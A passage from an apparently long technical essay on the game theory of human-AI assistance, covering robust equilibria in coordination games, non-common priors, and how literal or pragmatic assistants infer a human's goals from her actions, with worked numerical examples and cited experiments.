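A little noise can't lower the value much either. If noise changes what happens with probability at most ε, it changes the value of any fixed plan by at most ε times the difference between the best and worst payoffs. In the electronic mail game, the first message fails with overall probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, and each failure turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 2. This lowers the plan's expected payoff by 0.004 × 3 = 0.012, from a perfect 1 to 0.988. The best plan for the noisy game does at least as well as this one.

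The argument doesn't depend on how many levels of knowledge the players have, and it doesn't require a finite number of actions. It doesn't apply to Morris and Shin's other example, in which two generals choose where to meet on a long street, because the generals' payoffs were not shared. In dry weather, each general lost the square of the distance between them, plus the distance between the *other* general and the bar. With these payoffs, the generals ignored the weather in every equilibrium unless the forecast was perfect.

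Suppose instead that both generals receive the sum of the two payoffs. As long as the forecast is wrong no more than one time in six, going to the bar if it is dry and to the restaurant if it is wet is then an equilibrium, and the collapse no longer occurs. A general with a dry forecast could still hedge by standing a little way up the street, in case his friend is at the restaurant. But that would probably take them both further from what they want, and his payoff now includes his friend's loss as well as his own. If the forecast is wrong 1 percent of the time, the plan gives an average payoff of 0.97, compared with 0 for meeting at the same spot whatever the weather.

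### Potential games

The argument for the best joint plan is closely related to a theorem about potential games, a larger class of games. A game is a potential game if it has a potential function, which assigns a number to each combination of actions so that whenever one player alone switches actions, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If the players share a payoff, that payoff is itself a potential function.

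*Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (Ui, 1998) uses a test of robustness that Kajii and Morris developed in 1997. The test compares a game whose payoffs are common knowledge with every game with a common prior in which, with probability 1 − ε, the payoffs are the original ones and each player knows his or her own. In the remaining cases, at least one player is committed to some action regardless of what the other does. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if, for small ε, all these games have an equilibrium in which the players nearly always behave as they do in the original equilibrium.

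Ui proves that if a single combination of actions maximises the potential, it is robust. Let G\* be the highest value of the potential, G′ the second highest and G″ the lowest. Some equilibrium of the disturbed game then produces the maximising combination with probability at least

1 − ε (G\* − G″)/(G\* − G′).

The proof is similar to the argument above. We fix what the committed players do and let everyone else follow the plan that maximises the expected potential. This is an equilibrium, and its expected potential is at least (1 − ε)G\* + εG″, because the uncommitted players could always have aimed for G\*. The potential can't be that high on average unless the players reach G\* most of the time. In state b of the shared-loss game, the three values are 1, 0 and −2, so the bound is 1 − 3ε.

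The same theorem helps explain why the original electronic mail game fails. In state b, its payoffs also have a potential, which is 0 if both players choose A, −2 if they choose differently, and −1 if both choose B. The potential is highest when both choose A, although both would be better off with B. When the players share a loss, the same choices give the highest potential and the highest payoff.

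Ui also gives a common-payoff game with an equilibrium that earlier tests could not show to be robust. Two players each have three options. Each player earns 4 if both choose the first, 3 if both choose the second or both choose the third, and either 2 or nothing if their choices differ. The first option is guaranteed to be a player's best choice only if they think the other will choose it with probability at least 3/5. An earlier condition for robustness required the two players' thresholds to add up to less than 1, but here they add up to 1.2. Ui's theorem shows that both choosing the first option is robust, with a bound of 1 − 4ε, because it is the only way to earn 4.

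### When the payoffs are not quite shared

A real person bears the cost of her own effort, and an assistant might not take that cost into account. This is harmless in a game where both act once. Suppose choosing B costs the human some effort and the assistant ignores the cost. Nothing the assistant does can change that cost, so its incentives are the same as if it had counted it. The potential is then the human's own payoff. The argument fails over several rounds, because what the assistant does now can affect how hard the human has to work later.

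Private costs do more harm when both players have them. Suppose choosing B also has a cost for the assistant, perhaps because its developer trained it to save computation, and each player's cost is 0.6. In state b, both still prefer choosing B together, which gives them 0.4 each, to choosing A together, which gives them nothing. But the potential subtracts both costs from a single benefit, so its value for B is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, compared with 0 for A. The confidence needed to choose B rises from 0.40 to 0.52, just above the 0.497 of a player whose message has gone unanswered. If player 1 chooses A in state a, the earlier induction now holds, and both players choose A whatever their screens show. They earn 0.6 each, but would have earned about 0.75 by following the plan.

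If the AI has a different objective altogether, the game need not have a potential, and there may be no robust equilibrium. Ui cites Kajii and Morris's finding that some games have a unique equilibrium that is strict but still not robust. The finding holds for whole regions of payoffs, so changing the payoffs slightly doesn't make the equilibrium robust.

Even with fully shared payoffs, the argument only shows that a good equilibrium exists. Two players who expect each other to choose A will both choose A and earn 0.6. Ui's theorem doesn't help with the red and blue buttons either, because both conventions maximise the potential.

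### Two players who disagree about the error rate

The argument for the best joint plan relies on each plan having a single expected value. If the players have different priors, they can assign different expected values to the same plan, even though they agree on what every outcome is worth.

A small disagreement can be enough. In the shared-loss game, suppose each player thinks their own messages fail 1 percent of the time and the other player's fail only 0.5 percent of the time, and each knows that the other thinks this. Player 1 values the good plan at 0.988 and player 2 at 0.994, so both greatly prefer it to always choosing A.

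Now suppose player 1 has sent a message and received no confirmation. She thinks her message is about twice as likely to have failed as player 2's reply, so she assigns a probability of 0.669 to his having received nothing. That leaves a probability of 0.331 that he will choose B, which is below the 0.4 she needs, so she prefers A. Under her beliefs, this change raises the plan's value from 0.988 to 0.990, but under player 2's beliefs it lowers the value from 0.994 to 0.986. They could not disagree in this way if they had a common prior, because any change that helped one player would help both.

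Player 2 reasons the same way about his own messages, so the argument extends to each further message. Each player waiting for a reply thinks the other is probably one step behind, and copies what a player one step behind would do. If they don't randomise, the only equilibria left are always choosing A and always choosing B, and in both the players ignore the messages.

Oyama and Tercieux (2005), in *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors*, show how general this problem is. Their result relies on the idea of a rationalizable action. An action is rationalizable if it survives a process that repeatedly deletes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other player's remaining actions, until no more can be deleted. In state b of the shared-loss game, both A and B are rationalizable, since each is the best response to itself.

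Oyama and Tercieux start with a game whose payoffs are common knowledge and compare it with nearby games. In a nearby game, each player's own prior assigns a probability of at least 1 − ε to the payoffs being the original ones and to both players knowing this up to N levels. They prove that, except in special cases such as ties, an equilibrium is robust to all such changes only if it is the only rationalizable combination of actions. Increasing N does not make any other equilibrium robust. Choosing B together in state b is therefore not robust, although it gives both players the highest payoff in the table.

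The proof gives each player a numbered type. A player of type 0 has unusual payoffs that make some action A the best choice whatever the other player does. Every player with a higher number has the normal payoffs and is almost certain that the other player's number is one lower. Type 1 therefore expects the other player to choose A and does the same, type 2 expects this of type 1, and so on. Each player's prior can make low numbers as unlikely as we like, so the players nearly always have many levels of knowledge of the payoffs. If type 0's payoffs favor B instead, everyone chooses B, in a game just as close to the original. A common prior rules out this construction, because the two players cannot both be right nearly all the time in believing that the other has the lower number.

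In a companion paper, *On the strategic impact of an event under non-common priors*, Oyama and Tercieux (2012) measure how far a rare event's influence can spread in this way. With a common prior, the influence has an upper limit. The limit rises as the priors move apart, and if the priors are unrestricted, the influence can be arbitrarily large.

Mild disagreement is therefore safe in some games. Let r be the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same possibility. Oyama and Tercieux show that an equilibrium of a two-player game is robust to disagreements of up to r if each player is willing to play it whenever the other will do so with probability at least p, for some p below 1/(1 + r). In state b of the shared-loss game, p is 2/5, so r has to be below 1.5. Their theorem assumes that unusual payoffs are rare. State a is not rare, but the same limit applies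 to the messages. In the example above, r is about 2, which is over the limit. If each player thought the other's messages failed 0.7 percent of the time, r would be about 1.4. A player waiting for a reply would then have a confidence of 0.409, just above the 2/5 needed to choose B, and the good plan would be an equilibrium again.

The negative theorem shows only that, in the worst case, some pair of nearby priors defeats the equilibrium. Many other pairs may do no harm. But a human and an AI have little reason to share a prior, since the AI's comes from its developer or its training and the human's comes from her own experience. Each may also keep a false model of the other however much they interact.

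### Agreement up to a hundred levels

Even with a common prior, the best-plan argument shows only that players do well on average over the situations the prior allows. It doesn't establish what they do in any particular situation. Suppose the messages in the shared-loss game fail half the time. A player who gets no reply then assigns a probability of 2/3 to being a step ahead of the other, which makes B too risky. The error rate is above the threshold of 1/3, so the best joint plan is to always choose A. Two players whose computers exchange a hundred messages will still choose A, although they have a hundred levels of knowledge that the state is b. This hardly affects the average, because such a long exchange almost never happens.

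In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz study what we can conclude if we know the players' beliefs only up to some level and don't know how those beliefs arose. They use a version of the electronic mail game in which a player earns θ if both attack, θ − 1 if they attack alone, and 0 if they don't attack. When θ is 2/5, it is an equilibrium for both players to attack and also for neither to attack.

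They then embed this situation in two larger games, in which messages fail half the time. In the first, θ might instead be −2/5, and player 1 never attacks if she sees this value. The usual induction shows that nobody ever attacks. In the second, θ might instead be 6/5, and player 1 always attacks if she sees this value. The same induction shows that everybody always attacks. In both games, a player who has counted a hundred messages knows that θ is 2/5, knows that the other player knows it, and so on for a hundred levels. Yet the only rationalizable action is to stay home in the first game and to attack in the second.

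Weinstein and Yildiz's structure theorem extends this to any game with finitely many actions, provided that for each action, some possible payoff function makes it the best choice whatever the others do. Take any action that is rationalizable for a player in a model with finitely many types. For any finite level we choose, there is a player in another model whose beliefs are almost the same as hers up to that level, and for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. It stays the only one if his beliefs change slightly. So if we know the players' beliefs only up to some finite level, the safe predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable action. Assuming that people play an equilibrium, or even the best equilibrium, adds no safe predictions.

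A common prior alone doesn't help here. Oyama and Tercieux cite a result by Barton Lipman that, under mild conditions, a model with a common prior can reproduce any finite number of levels of belief from a model without one. The good equilibrium survives in Ui's theorem because the theorem also requires that the original payoffs were very likely from the start. In both of Weinstein and Yildiz's games, θ had only a 50 percent chance of being 2/5. Weinstein and Yildiz argue that in many real situations there is no earlier stage at which such a probability would make sense, because people simply have the beliefs they have. Which theorem is relevant to an assistant therefore depends on the question. Shared payoffs help a developer who wants to know how well an assistant will do across a million users, because the developer can average over them. They don't give the same help to someone who wants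 to predict what one user will do, knowing only some of her beliefs about the assistant's beliefs.

### When only the human knows the goal

Ui's theorem and Oyama and Tercieux's theorem both start from a game in which nobody has private information, so neither covers assistance games in general. Oyama and Tercieux's negative result still applies to the special case where the prior gives one goal probability 1, but Ui's positive result needs another step before it can be used.

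One way to take that step is to treat a whole policy as a single action. In the block game, each player then chooses a policy before the human learns the target, and the payoff is the average score. If the two shapes are equally likely, the best pair of policies scores 2, the next best 1 and the worst −1. Ui's bound is again 1 − 3ε. So if there is a 1 percent chance that one player is committed to some fixed policy, such as always building beside the column, the game still has an equilibrium in which they use the best pair at least 97 percent of the time. This covers only disturbances that arise before the human sees the target, not small changes in what the players learn about the goal.

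Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, allow for such changes while keeping a common prior. Their opening example is a common-payoff game in which the players' behaviour is not robust, although their payoff is safe. Two players each choose α or β. In one state they earn 1 if their choices match, and in the other they earn 1 if their choices differ. The states are equally likely and neither player knows which holds, so every plan earns ½ on average.

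Now let chance draw a whole number n, where each number is slightly less likely than the one before. The players' choices should match if n is odd and differ if n is even and above 0. If n is 0, which has a small probability ε, player 1 does best with α whatever player 2 chooses, and player 2 wants to choose differently from player 1. Player 1 learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains n, and player 2 learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains it. Each player therefore still thinks odd and even numbers are almost equally likely, as in the original game.

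But their information overlaps, so each can work out what the other will do. Player 1 chooses α if n is 0, so player 2 chooses β on learning that n is 0 or 1, since 0 is slightly more likely. Player 1 then chooses β on learning that n is 1 or 2, and the same reasoning determines the remaining choices. In the only equilibrium, the players match whenever n is odd and differ whenever it is even. They earn 1 every time, double the payoff in the original game, after only a tiny change in what each player knew. No equilibrium of the original game is close to this behaviour.

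Morris and Ui therefore broaden the definition of an equilibrium. They let a device recommend an action to each player, provided the player learns nothing from the recommendation alone about the state or about what the other knows. The two recommendations may still be correlated, as the players' choices are in the example. They prove that in any potential game, the set of such arrangements that maximise the expected potential is robust. In a common-payoff game, these are the arrangements with the highest expected payoff. Every nearby game then has an equilibrium, in this broader sense, close to one of them.

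An ordinary equilibrium, with no device, is robust under stronger conditions. The actions must have an order in which each player has more reason to choose a higher action if the other does too, and a single ordinary equilibrium must maximise the potential. The shared-loss game meets both conditions if player 1 sends a single message. The block game also meets them if the players place their blocks at the same time, with "on top" as the higher action for the human and "beside" for the assistant. The game with the two buttons does not meet both conditions, so the theorem shows only that its set of best arrangements is robust.

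## When the assistant misreads what the human's actions mean

An assistant with an accurate prior over goals can still learn the wrong goal if its model of the human is wrong. The most closely studied error is assuming that the human is teaching when she is only doing the task, or the reverse.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates both versions with a robot that may walk on pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on grass. The robot watches a person go to a destination that is equally far by either route. If grass is forbidden, she keeps to the pavement. If grass is allowed and she only wants to arrive, she is equally likely to take either route. If grass is allowed and she wants the robot to learn this, she always crosses the grass.

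The example involves four roles, each of which builds on the one before:

- The literal human acts as if she were working alone.
- The literal assistant assumes that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what they will tell a literal assistant.
- The pragmatic assistant assumes that the human is pedagogic.

The sequence could go on to a human who teaches the pragmatic assistant, and so on, but most of the research stops here.

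Suppose the assistant initially thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then the person walks on the pavement. A literal assistant now assigns a probability of 2/3 to grass being forbidden, while a pragmatic one is certain of it. If the person is literal and just happened to choose the pavement, the pragmatic assistant may be certain of something false. If she is pedagogic, she meant to remove all doubt, but the literal assistant still has some.

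Two assistants can therefore learn different things from identical behaviour. In a cooking simulation by Fisac and colleagues, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. When she waits on her second turn, the pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it helps her make soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but fails. In a version with four recipes, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot cook the right one 97 percent of the time if the human makes occasional mistakes, compared with 46 percent for a literal pair. With a perfectly rational human the figures are 100 and 71 percent, and with a very erratic one they are 29 and 24 percent.

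These figures compare pairs in which the robot has the right model of the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also simulated humans who did not behave as the robot's training assumed. The optimal plan in its cooking game depends heavily on the human teaching the robot what she wants. If she wants a sandwich, she waits a turn, because preparing any ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot. Averaged over robots trained with different models of the human, the pair made the right recipe more than 90 percent of the time if the human taught. If she ignored the robot's need to learn, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time when she was rational and about 40 percent when she was not.

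### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about these mismatches. Write U(human, assistant) for the average payoff of a pair. In any game with common payoffs,

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The proof has three steps, one for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic assistant is a best response to the pedagogic human, so no other assistant earns more with her.
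2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal human does, because Milli and Dragan define her as someone whose teaching improves on literal behaviour or at least does no harm.
3. The literal assistant is a best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic assistant can't earn more with her.

The human doesn't have to teach well. She can be irrational in any way, as long as her attempts to inform the literal assistant don't lower the payoff, which can be points in a task or the accuracy of the assistant's inference.

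It follows that an assistant never does better by treating a literal human as a teacher than by treating a teacher as a literal human, and it usually does worse. The pragmatic assistant does better with pedagogic humans and worse with literal ones. Developers can't choose who uses the assistant, so which assistant they should build depends on how many humans there are of each kind and how large the differences in performance are. The literal assistant has the better worst case, and Milli and Dragan recommend it because developers often won't know which kind of human will use it.

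### People who try to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from an earlier experiment, reported in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Ho and colleagues recruited sixty people online and excluded two for missing data. Each participant moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points, and lost 2 points for stepping on a dangerous tile. Each of three colours (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which one applied.

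One group simply earned points. The other group also earned points, but the experimenters told them that another person would watch their route and use what they learned from it on a different grid, and that the demonstrator would receive the learner's points as well. People in this second group walked over several safe colours when plain white tiles would have done, and went back and forth over the boundaries between safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. Despite this teaching, the two groups earned about the same number of points on their own grids.

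Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from people who were teaching than from people who were not. This is the second inequality in the ranking, observed in real behaviour.

The evidence for the first inequality was weaker. Milli and Dragan had a literal and a pragmatic assistant guess the reward function from each route, using models of the human whose settings earlier researchers had fitted to the same demonstrations. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal assistant with people who were teaching. However, with people who were teaching, the literal assistant was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. That difference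 was not statistically significant, and the pragmatic assistant was more accurate when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated pedagogic humans.

So people who are trying to teach must differ from the model of a pedagogic human. Perhaps some of them don't really teach. The pedagogic model described 70.0 percent of the teaching group better than the literal model did, while the literal model better described 89.7 percent of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 percent taught, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

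They also tried a model in which a person follows the pedagogic model with probability α at each move and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the teaching group best, but even values of 0.01 and 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because each pure model treats some moves that people made as almost impossible, and mixing in a little of the other model prevents this. For the same reason, an assistant can rule out the human's true goal after a single move if its model treats that move as almost impossible under that goal.

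Inconsistent teaching explains only part of the result. Even at 90 percent, the pragmatic assistant would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people depart from the pedagogic model in other ways that nobody has identified, and that the literal assistant is more robust to them. Giving the pragmatic assistant the better-fitting mixture as its model of the human did not make the assistant more accurate.

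The data are also limited because the participants believed they were teaching another person and never saw what the learner made of their demonstration. A pilot study in the paper on the generalized Bellman update used virtual robots instead. Twelve people, most with a technical background, cooked with a "student" robot that assumed they would teach and an "observer" robot that did not, and they knew which was which. The two robots succeeded about equally often with two, three or four possible recipes, but the student robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the twelve people preferred the student robot.

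Many participants reported behaving in much the same way with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If most people did this, the study in effect compared two assistants both working with pedagogic humans. The pragmatic assistant had a clear advantage only in the hardest task. The study had only twelve participants, and they knew what kind of robot they had, so it can't show how often people teach when nobody has told them.

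### How a better model of behaviour can give worse inferences

An assistant whose model predicts behaviour better does not always infer goals better. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example of two goals, three actions and two models. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to each action.

| | Action x | Action y | Action z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
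| Goal 2, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal 2, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Nine people then act. Of the three with goal 1, two choose x and one chooses y. Of the six with goal 2, two choose y and four choose z. Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly, and it gives the nine actions four times the probability that model 2 does.

Now let an assistant infer the goals, starting from a belief that the two are equally likely. Under either model, x and z reveal the goal with certainty, so only the three people who chose y matter. With model 1, y leaves each goal at ½, and the assistant gives the three true goals a combined probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125. With model 2, y points to goal 2 with probability 2/3, which is right for two of the three people, and the combined probability is ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.148. The worse predictor infers better. (Milli and Dragan print one factor of ⅔ too many in this last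 product, which would reverse the result.)

The example depends on a mistaken prior. Six of the nine people had goal 2, but the assistant assumed an even split, and model 2's error happens to make up for this. If the assistant starts with a probability of 2/3 for goal 2, model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128.

The general point survives with a correct prior, as long as the models are imperfect. For any model m and prior p,

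p(goal) × m(action | goal) = m(action) × m(goal | action).

With the prior fixed, a model can therefore predict better by capturing more accurately either how often people take each action overall or which goals lie behind each action. Only the second helps the assistant. A model that captured how often people wander in circles might predict routes much better and still be slightly worse at inferring people's goals from the circling.

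*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model of the human can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred goal. If actions vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true goal is very far from the inferred one. This human departs from the model only at the precise actions that appear in the data, a coincidence that real people are unlikely to produce.

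They also prove a reassuring result. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, concave function of the goal's parameters, the average squared error in the inferred goal is at most 2/c times the divergence between the human's behaviour and the model's predictions, where c measures the curvature. Halving the divergence therefore halves this limit. The condition means, roughly, that if the human comes to value something more and an action becomes less attractive as a result, valuing that thing still more never makes the action attractive again.

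Hong and colleagues take this as a reason to keep improving models of people. The theorem is compatible with Milli and Dragan's example, because the actual error can rise while staying below a falling limit. The theorem also concerns only the error in the inferred goal, not the consequences of acting on it. In the block game, a small shift in the assistant's belief, from just below ½ to just above it, changes which shape gets built.

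An assistant can also misread behaviour by wrongly assuming that the human is close to rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared an assistant that knew how a simulated human was irrational with one that always assumed she was close to rational. Having the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted human may head for a small nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. An assistant that assumes she saw both will conclude that the nearby one is worth nearly as much to her.

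*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers an assistant that is wrong about which options the human had. If a shopper had no way to judge the cheaper product on its merits, a robot that doesn't realise this will learn that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst for her true goal among the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot becomes more confident that she has the opposite goal. Other errors about her options do much less harm, so a designer who can't avoid every error may be able to favour the milder ones.

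### A goal the human cannot convey

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that literal assistants also have a serious defect. In the block game, a block beside the column raises a literal assistant's belief in the wide shape from b to 2b/(1 + b), which exceeds ½ only if b is above ⅓.

If b is lower, a human who wants the wide shape has no way to get it. If she builds beside the column, the assistant still thinks the tall shape is likelier and puts its block on top. If she builds on top, the assistant is certain that she wants the tall shape and builds beside. Either way they complete the tall one. Assuming that she reasons better wouldn't help the assistant, because 2b/(1 + b) is already the probability it would give the wide shape after seeing a perfectly rational literal human build beside the column. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling.

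The general formula covers any two goals. Suppose that a human working alone would have k equally good first actions for her true goal and m for a rival goal, that all k are among the m, and that she takes one of them. If the prior probabilities of the two goals are b and b′, the literal assistant's belief in the true goal can rise no higher than

mb / (mb + kb′).

In the block game, k is 1 and m is 2. The ceiling is a problem whenever every action that is sensible for one goal is equally sensible for another.

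A pragmatic assistant can exceed the ceiling, but only if the human has a reason to choose one block over the other. If b is 0.2 and the literal assistant never makes mistakes, she has no such reason, because she gets the tall shape and the same score whichever block she chooses. A pragmatic assistant would then have nothing to interpret. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore let the pedagogic human expect the literal assistant to make occasional mistakes, which are more frequent when it is less sure of the goal.

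With moderate noise (β = 1 for the assistant), the literal assistant responds to a block beside the column by adding another beside it 34 percent of the time. It responds to a block on top by adding another on top only 12 percent of the time, since it is then certain of the goal. A human who wants the wide shape gains about 0.92 points on average by building beside the column, because the assistant's mistake would then help her. One who wants the tall shape gains about 0.44 by building on top, because the assistant is then less likely to make a mistake. The human's best action now depends on her goal, so an assistant that expects this can infer the goal from a single block.

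These incentives shrink rapidly as the literal assistant becomes more reliable. If β is 10, the human who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.0025 points by building on top. A perfectly rational human would still do it, but a real person would hardly notice the difference. The convention is much easier to sustain than to discover, because once the assistant is pragmatic, a human who wants the tall shape gets 2 points by building on top and nothing by building beside.

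Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if the pedagogic human's best actions differ for any two goals and the team can still score as much with those actions as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. In such a game, a pragmatic assistant can infer the goal from the human's first action. They prove that the resulting pair of policies is an optimal equilibrium of the whole game, however long it lasts. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has, far less than assistance games usually require.

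The conditions exclude many games. Since each goal needs an action of its own, there can't be more goals than actions. The office-supplies example doesn't meet the conditions, because the human has infinitely many possible goals and only three choices. The game with the red and blue buttons doesn't meet them either, because a literal assistant learns nothing from either button press.

In their reply, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mainly argue that a pragmatic assistant's strategy gives the human more influence over the outcome, even if its model of her is inaccurate. They describe the assistant as corrigible, meaning that she can correct it whatever it believed at first. In the block game, the pragmatic assistant always places its own block beside the column, so the human's block alone determines the shape. When b is below ⅓, the literal assistant responds to her block by doing the opposite,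 which leaves her with no influence.

The test that accompanies the theory is a calculation with no human participants. It traces the assistant's belief for different priors and degrees of human rationality, with two goals and two sensible placements. It confirms that the pragmatic assistant gets past the ceiling if people follow the convention closely enough, but it can't show whether they would. Under the same formulas, if b is 0.2 and the assistant's β is 1, the human's β must be nearly 3 for one block beside the column to convince the pragmatic assistant that she wants the wide shape. If the assistant expects her to be more erratic than that, it builds the tall shape every time, as the literal assistant does.

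### The four pairings in points

The block game is small enough that we can compare the two arguments directly. Suppose b is 0.2 and this prior is correct, so one user in five wants the wide shape. Literal users who want the tall shape choose at random between their two good placements. The pragmatic assistant takes a block beside the column to mean "wide" and a block on top to mean "tall".

| Human | Assistant | Points if she wants the wide shape | Points if she wants the tall shape | Average |
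|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages match Milli and Dragan's ranking. A developer who switches from the literal to the pragmatic assistant gains 0.4 points for each pedagogic user and loses 0.4 for each literal one, so the switch produces a net gain if more than half of the users know the convention.

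For other values of b below ⅓, let q be the share of users who know it. The literal assistant earns 2(1 − b) on average. The pragmatic assistant earns 2 with users who know the convention and 1 + b with the others, so it does better if

q > (1 − 3b) / (1 − b).

At b = 0.1 this is 78 percent, and at b = 0.3 it is 14 percent. When b is above ⅓, the two assistants behave identically because both always build beside the column.

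The averages don't show which users get the wrong shape. Suppose that twenty of a hundred users want the wide shape, the other eighty want the tall one, and exactly half of each group know the convention. The literal assistant builds the wrong shape for all twenty who want the wide one, including the ten who are trying to teach it. The pragmatic assistant builds the right shape for all twenty. But of the forty users who want the tall shape and don't know the convention, half happen to build beside the column and get the wide shape instead, so the pragmatic assistant also fails twenty people.

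The literal assistant's failures always affect people with the less common goal, who can do nothing to prevent them. The pragmatic assistant's failures affect people with the common goal who made a sensible move without knowing what it would signal. They could have had what they wanted by building on top. This supports what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say about control, but control helps people little if they don't know they have it. Whether developers can teach users such a convention, and what happens when users hold false beliefs about how the system works, are separate questions.

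The comparison also depends on the prior being right. Suppose the assistant still starts at 0.2 but half of the users want the wide shape. The literal assistant then earns only 1 point on average, whether or not the users are literal. The pragmatic assistant earns 1.5 even if every user is literal, because it acts the same way whatever its prior is. This reverses the last inequality in Milli and Dragan's ranking, because their third step requires the literal assistant to be a best response to the literal human, and with the wrong prior it no longer is. The literal assistant is therefore safer if the developer knows the users' goals better than their habits, but it can be riskier if the developer is badly wrong about their goals.

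### Working out which kind of human it is

An assistant doesn't have to assume that everyone is literal or that everyone is pedagogic. It can treat q as one more quantity in its model. A user who wants the tall shape then builds beside the column with probability (1 − q)/2, and after seeing a block there the assistant gives the wide shape a probability of

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − q)/2).

This exceeds ½ exactly when q exceeds (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). An assistant with the correct q therefore acts like whichever of the two assistants earns more on average. It still fails the same twenty people out of a hundred in the example. In Milli and Dragan's data, a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour did not improve the assistant's performance. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots simpler so that people find them easier to teach.

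Repeated interaction can help the assistant tell whether a user is pedagogic or literal, if it learns after each build which shape she wanted. A pedagogic user who wants the tall shape never builds beside the column, so a user who wants that shape and places even one block there must be literal. If she instead builds on top five times in a row when she wants the tall shape, an assistant that began with even odds will be 97 percent sure that she is pedagogic. Builds for the wide shape don't help the assistant tell the two kinds of user apart, because both build beside the column.

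Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models can adapt to a partner in this way. The model built structures from written instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. One simulated speaker, Pia, left out only what the context supplied, so "stack two blocks" after a blue tower meant two blue blocks. The other, Lisa, was reliable only about what she said, and the obvious guess about what she left out was wrong for eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. A correct structure earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 10. Asking a question lost 5, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake was above one in four. The best approach was therefore to ask Lisa questions but not Pia.

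In a version of the task where they could not ask questions, the three models, all released in 2025, reported less confidence after incomplete instructions from Lisa than after incomplete instructions from Pia. The gap was largest for GPT-5.1, at 0.6 points on a four-point scale, and smallest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.1. But this hardly affected what the models did when they could ask questions. Over twenty instructions from each speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia an average of 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. GPT-5.1 asked both speakers almost no questions and built only 73 percent of the structures correctly.

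People did adjust to the speaker. Bila and colleagues compare the models with forty human participants, the half of an earlier sample who had asked at least one question. These participants responded with a question to 27.5 percent of Pia's instructions and 37.1 percent of Lisa's, although nobody answered them. The models had a much stronger reason to ask but still treated the two speakers nearly alike, so an assistant can recognize that its partner is literal without changing how it acts. Newer models may do better.

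The share of people who teach may also depend on what they think they are dealing with. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) studied the reverse situation, in which an assistant speaks and a human interprets it. The 114 participants watched the readings of four drones while a voice assistant warned them of problems. One version of the assistant described every problem in full. The other kept track of what each person already knew and shortened its warnings accordingly, saying only "battery low" to someone who had reason to expect trouble with drone 3. People understood the shortened warnings almost as reliably as the full ones, and they caught more problems because the assistant had time to mention more.

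People can treat a machine as a cooperative speaker when the task rewards it, but they don't always do so. Das and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people read the same ambiguous message less pragmatically if they believed ChatGPT had written it than if they believed a person had, even though they rated ChatGPT's abilities highly. Someone who doesn't expect a machine to choose its words with her in mind may not expect it to look for a message in her actions either, and she would then have little reason to put one there.

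## When the human is mistaken about the game or unaware of part of it

A person can lack knowledge of the game in several ways, which require different mathematics. For example, a woman might book a train journey every week through an AI assistant that remembers her past requests, including those for a quiet carriage, an aisle seat and an invoice made out to her employer. She may be unsure whether it remembers, she may be sure that it doesn't, or the possibility may never have occurred to her.

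### Three users with the same assistant

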